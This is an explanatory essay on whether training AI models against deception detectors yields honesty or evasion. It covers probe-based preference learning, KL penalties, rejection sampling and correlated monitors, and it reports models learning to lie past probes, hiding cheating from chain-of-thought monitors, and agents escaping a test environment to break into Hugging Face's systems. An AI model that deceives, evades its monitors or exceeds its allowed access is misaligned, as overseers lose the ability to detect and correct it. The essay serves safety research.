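A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raised this problem in 2019 as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers add an acceptability predicate (a checkable property that rules out deception) to the loss in a training process that would otherwise produce a misaligned AI, the finished model will appear to have that property. If the model does have the property, the method has worked. Otherwise, the developers have made its bad behaviour harder to detect and have in effect trained it to deceive them.

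Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that a check for something like myopia only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. The remaining danger is that gradient descent will by chance find a model that passes the check without having the property. He regarded this as ordinary overfitting and thought developers could solve it.

This reply removes the scheming opponent from the problem, but gradient descent can find a loophole without one. It adjusts every weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, so if a small change would satisfy the overseer and a real repair would take a large one, it will probably make the small change. Whether the overfitting is solvable depends on how small a change such loopholes require, which nobody could have known in 2019.

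Christiano warned in 2018 that repeatedly training failures away may leave only those the overseer can't understand. This is a different danger, because no fault has to become better hidden. If a model has 100 faults and the overseer can understand 90 of them, enough rounds of training would leave only the other ten. The model would be safer than before, but the overseer's tools would find nothing, just as they would if it had no faults.

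Christiano would therefore train this way only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. If developers felt at all unsure and their tools revealed one potential catastrophe, he thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe to train a language model and measured whether the model became honest or learned to evade the probe. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

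The experiment assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it, and expensive ones prefer the truth. The probe reads each answer and sends the suspicious ones to an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds with a formula that gives a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The lie wins the comparison with probability

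$$\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}},$$

which is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The best strategy for the model is still to lie, provided the lie gets past the probe.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these comparisons in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the comparisons scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore lets the model explore, and can reinforce evasive wording it happens to produce.

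The difference was very large. When the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. DPO kept the rate under 25% at realistic levels of detection. These are the results for three of the trained models on the same 100 questions:

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
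|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Labels can favour honesty overall and still train a model to lie. With a probe that catches 70% of lies, the lie wins only about 30% of comparisons ($0.3\times0.73+0.7\times0.12$). A model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss should therefore have told the truth, but the GRPO models lied because they had learned which ones it missed.

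A second safeguard was a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong penalty reduced the rate of lying towards zero. With the weakest penalties, the answers degenerated into a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies.

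Llama-3.1-8B was an ordinary chat model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and nobody had given it a hidden aim. Overfitting alone made it lie almost constantly. But the experiments also support the view in Hubinger's reply that the overfitting is solvable, since using an accurate probe or tying the model closely to an honest reference model was enough to prevent most of it.

The setup is harsher than Hubinger's in that it rewards the model more for a successful lie than for the truth. It is milder in that the probe read the activations of the original model as it processed the trained model's answers, and influenced training only through the labels. The trained model could therefore evade the probe by changing its wording, but not by changing how it represented a lie internally. A penalty computed from the trained model's own activations would make both kinds of evasion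 possible.

### Larger models

More capable models might evade a detector better because they need fewer examples to learn what gets past it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this at FAR.AI in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used a method similar to GRPO to train Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, and adjusted the KL penalty automatically so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

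With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was solid when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. Below that, it was marginally significant and depended on one run of the largest model. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

The larger models lied less because they began the final stage of training from a more honest reference model, and the KL penalty kept them near it. They did so even though, when the probe missed more lies, the larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies, which by itself should have produced more lying. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can preserve honesty in large models, but not that it would make a deceptive model honest. A KL penalty would keep a deceptive model close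 to its starting point.

Even in the best of these Llama results, one answer in seven is an undetected lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training, so a lower threshold would catch some of these lies. It would not have helped much in one example, where an activist asked how her protest was going and the system's background notes said that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. A trained model left out the leak and talked about police patrols and counter-protesters instead. The probe scored this answer 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave another model's truthful answer.

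The probes also raised many false alarms when their training data differed from the data they had to judge. When the two matched, a probe that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged under 3% of truthful answers in every model with more than a billion parameters. A probe trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers in the Qwen models. At its most sensitive settings, a probe trained on other systems' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. An overseer judging a model in situations nobody can stage will always face this kind of mismatch.

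A simpler version of the method drops the expensive labellers and penalises every flagged answer, true or false. Surprisingly, it did about as well as the standard version, even though false alarms should matter most here. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a probe that caught at least 90% of lies, roughly 10% to 20% of answers were undetected lies under both versions. The simpler version still worked in a test where the probe wrongly flagged up to half of truthful answers. The experiment didn't measure whether the models became less useful.

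### Putting the signal into the reward

A similar but more direct approach than Hubinger's makes the detector's score part of the reward, and the evidence on it is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which using deception probes this way could teach a model to hide its deception, although a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the probe prevented this. Cundy and Gleave cite a more encouraging case, in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) by using a probe for it to help choose among a model's answers. Other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade monitors of their activations when trained to do so.

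The same thing can happen to a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. When Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model's reasoning stopped triggering the monitor. Written reasoning may be especially easy to alter this way, because a model can often reach the same answer while writing something different.

In this work, the models that ended up honest were generally trained with a detector that missed few lies and with limits on how far training could move them from a trusted starting point. Both conditions are hard to guarantee for the deception that worries Hubinger. Nobody can measure a detection rate on natural deception without examples of it, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the most advanced systems, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

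### Rejecting models instead of retraining them

Developers can also leave the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to keep the finished model. Matt MacDermott's 2025 post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer. In its invented example, a developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass.

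If the developer adds the test to the loss, every model will pass, and probably still only 10% will be aligned. Training makes the tiny change and leaves the aim alone. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the probability that the first one to pass is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob announces the sentence on a poster, so people who don't speak French look up the translation before they reach him.

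The example assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned, but the lie-detector experiments suggest that it sometimes does. Of 1,000 models in the example, 100 are aligned, 90 are misaligned but pass, and 810 are misaligned and fail. If training against the test made a fraction $c$ of those 810 aligned, the proportion of aligned models would be $(100+810c)/1000$, which exceeds 50% when $c$ is above about 0.49. Training on the detector is therefore the better choice if it aligns more than half of the misaligned models it changes, but a developer would need some other way to find out whether it had.

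Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so a developer using rejection would also have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Rejection helps little if the test is weak. MacDermott grants that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejection raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

### How repeated rejection weakens a detector

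A commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. This correlation changes the calculation a great deal, even though no model trains on the test.

Take the extreme case, with a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The developer keeps training models until one passes. If the ideas work, the $n$th model is the first to pass with probability $0.1^{n-1}\times0.9$. If they don't, the probability is $0.9^{n-1}\times0.1$. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives the probability that the first model to pass is aligned:

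| Which model is the first to pass | If each idea succeeds or fails independently | If all the ideas work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1.2% |

In the second column of results, a pass after one failure gives the developer no more reason to trust the model than before any testing, and a pass after two failures gives less. The test is equally accurate on each new model. But a developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass whether or not any of the ideas work, so the pass is weak evidence compared with the earlier failures. Christiano's advice to treat one discovered catastrophe as a near miss makes sense here, because a serious rework might replace ideas that all fail for the same reason.

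Developers can weaken a detector further by using its results to choose between training methods. Suppose they have two methods, each of which produces aligned models 10% of the time. The detector passes 90% of aligned models from either method, but it catches 90% of the misaligned models from the first and only half of those from the second. The first method's models therefore pass 18% of the time and the second's 54%, so a developer who picks the method with the higher pass rate will choose the second. A model that passes is then aligned with a probability of about 17%, compared with 50% under the first method. The developer has selected for deception that the detector misses, even though the detector was never part of the training loss.

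MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. He argues that overfitting to a validation score, which people use to choose between models, has in practice been a much smaller problem than overfitting to a training objective. Gradient descent can make a great many tiny adjustments in response to the signal, while a developer who tests ten finished models gets only ten scores. The advantage of validation shrinks as testing becomes easy and automatic, because a developer who tests thousands of versions during training selects much more strongly for models that score well.

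### Detectors held back for testing

A developer with several detectors can train on some and keep others for a final test. Cundy and Gleave recommend such additional monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in labelling. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to treating training signals and tests as naturally separate, because ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment. It argues that some signals are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

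How much a detector kept out of training helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Suppose each detector misses 10% of lies, and training leaves only the lies that the first one misses. If their mistakes are independent, the second will still catch 90% of the remaining lies. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses, as might happen with two probes that read the same activations, it will catch only 20%, even though developers testing it alone would have measured the same 10% miss rate.

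Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that training only removes lies the first detector catches. Training may also create new lies that neither detector has been exposed to. In the discussion of these posts, one commenter proposed an experiment to test this. Researchers would train models with planted misbehaviour against one of several detection methods, then measure how much the misbehaviour declined and how much worse the other methods became at detecting what was left.

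Cundy and Gleave found somewhat encouraging results with a simpler version of this test. Their most deceptive GRPO model had adapted to the threshold used in training, with many of its lies scoring just below it but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, though it would also have raised more false alarms. However, a reserved detector stops being independent once developers use its results to reject one model and choose the next, because it then influences which models they keep.

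### What developers do

OpenAI in effect reserves the chain of thought for monitoring. On September 28, 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader that can read the reasoning may reward a model for writing reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less informative to monitors. Under the guidelines, graders should still penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test and set levels at which to block a model, which uses a detector to reject models.

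OpenAI has not always followed this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had received the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A rule against training on a signal evidently needs checks to enforce it, because a grader can receive the signal by accident.

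OpenAI also uses probes during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and people respond to serious alerts. The probes can raise an alarm without their scores entering the reward. OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is a good result for the combined system, but it doesn't show how much the probes contributed, and OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it ran the test.

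Cundy and Gleave wrote in 2025 that some developers were already building monitors into their training, and expected lie detectors to follow because they reduce the need for expensive labels. Their example, the work by Baker and colleagues, was about written reasoning, so it isn't evidence that any company trains its products on signals from activations.

A signal kept out of the reward can still influence development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes measuring how reliably monitors can detect a model's bad behaviour, both during training and before release. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it has held back models, including GPT‑6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. If the developers change the training after a bad result and test again, the outcome depends partly on what their monitors can detect.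 Knowing how many earlier versions failed, and what the developers changed each time, would help an outsider judge how much to trust a final pass.
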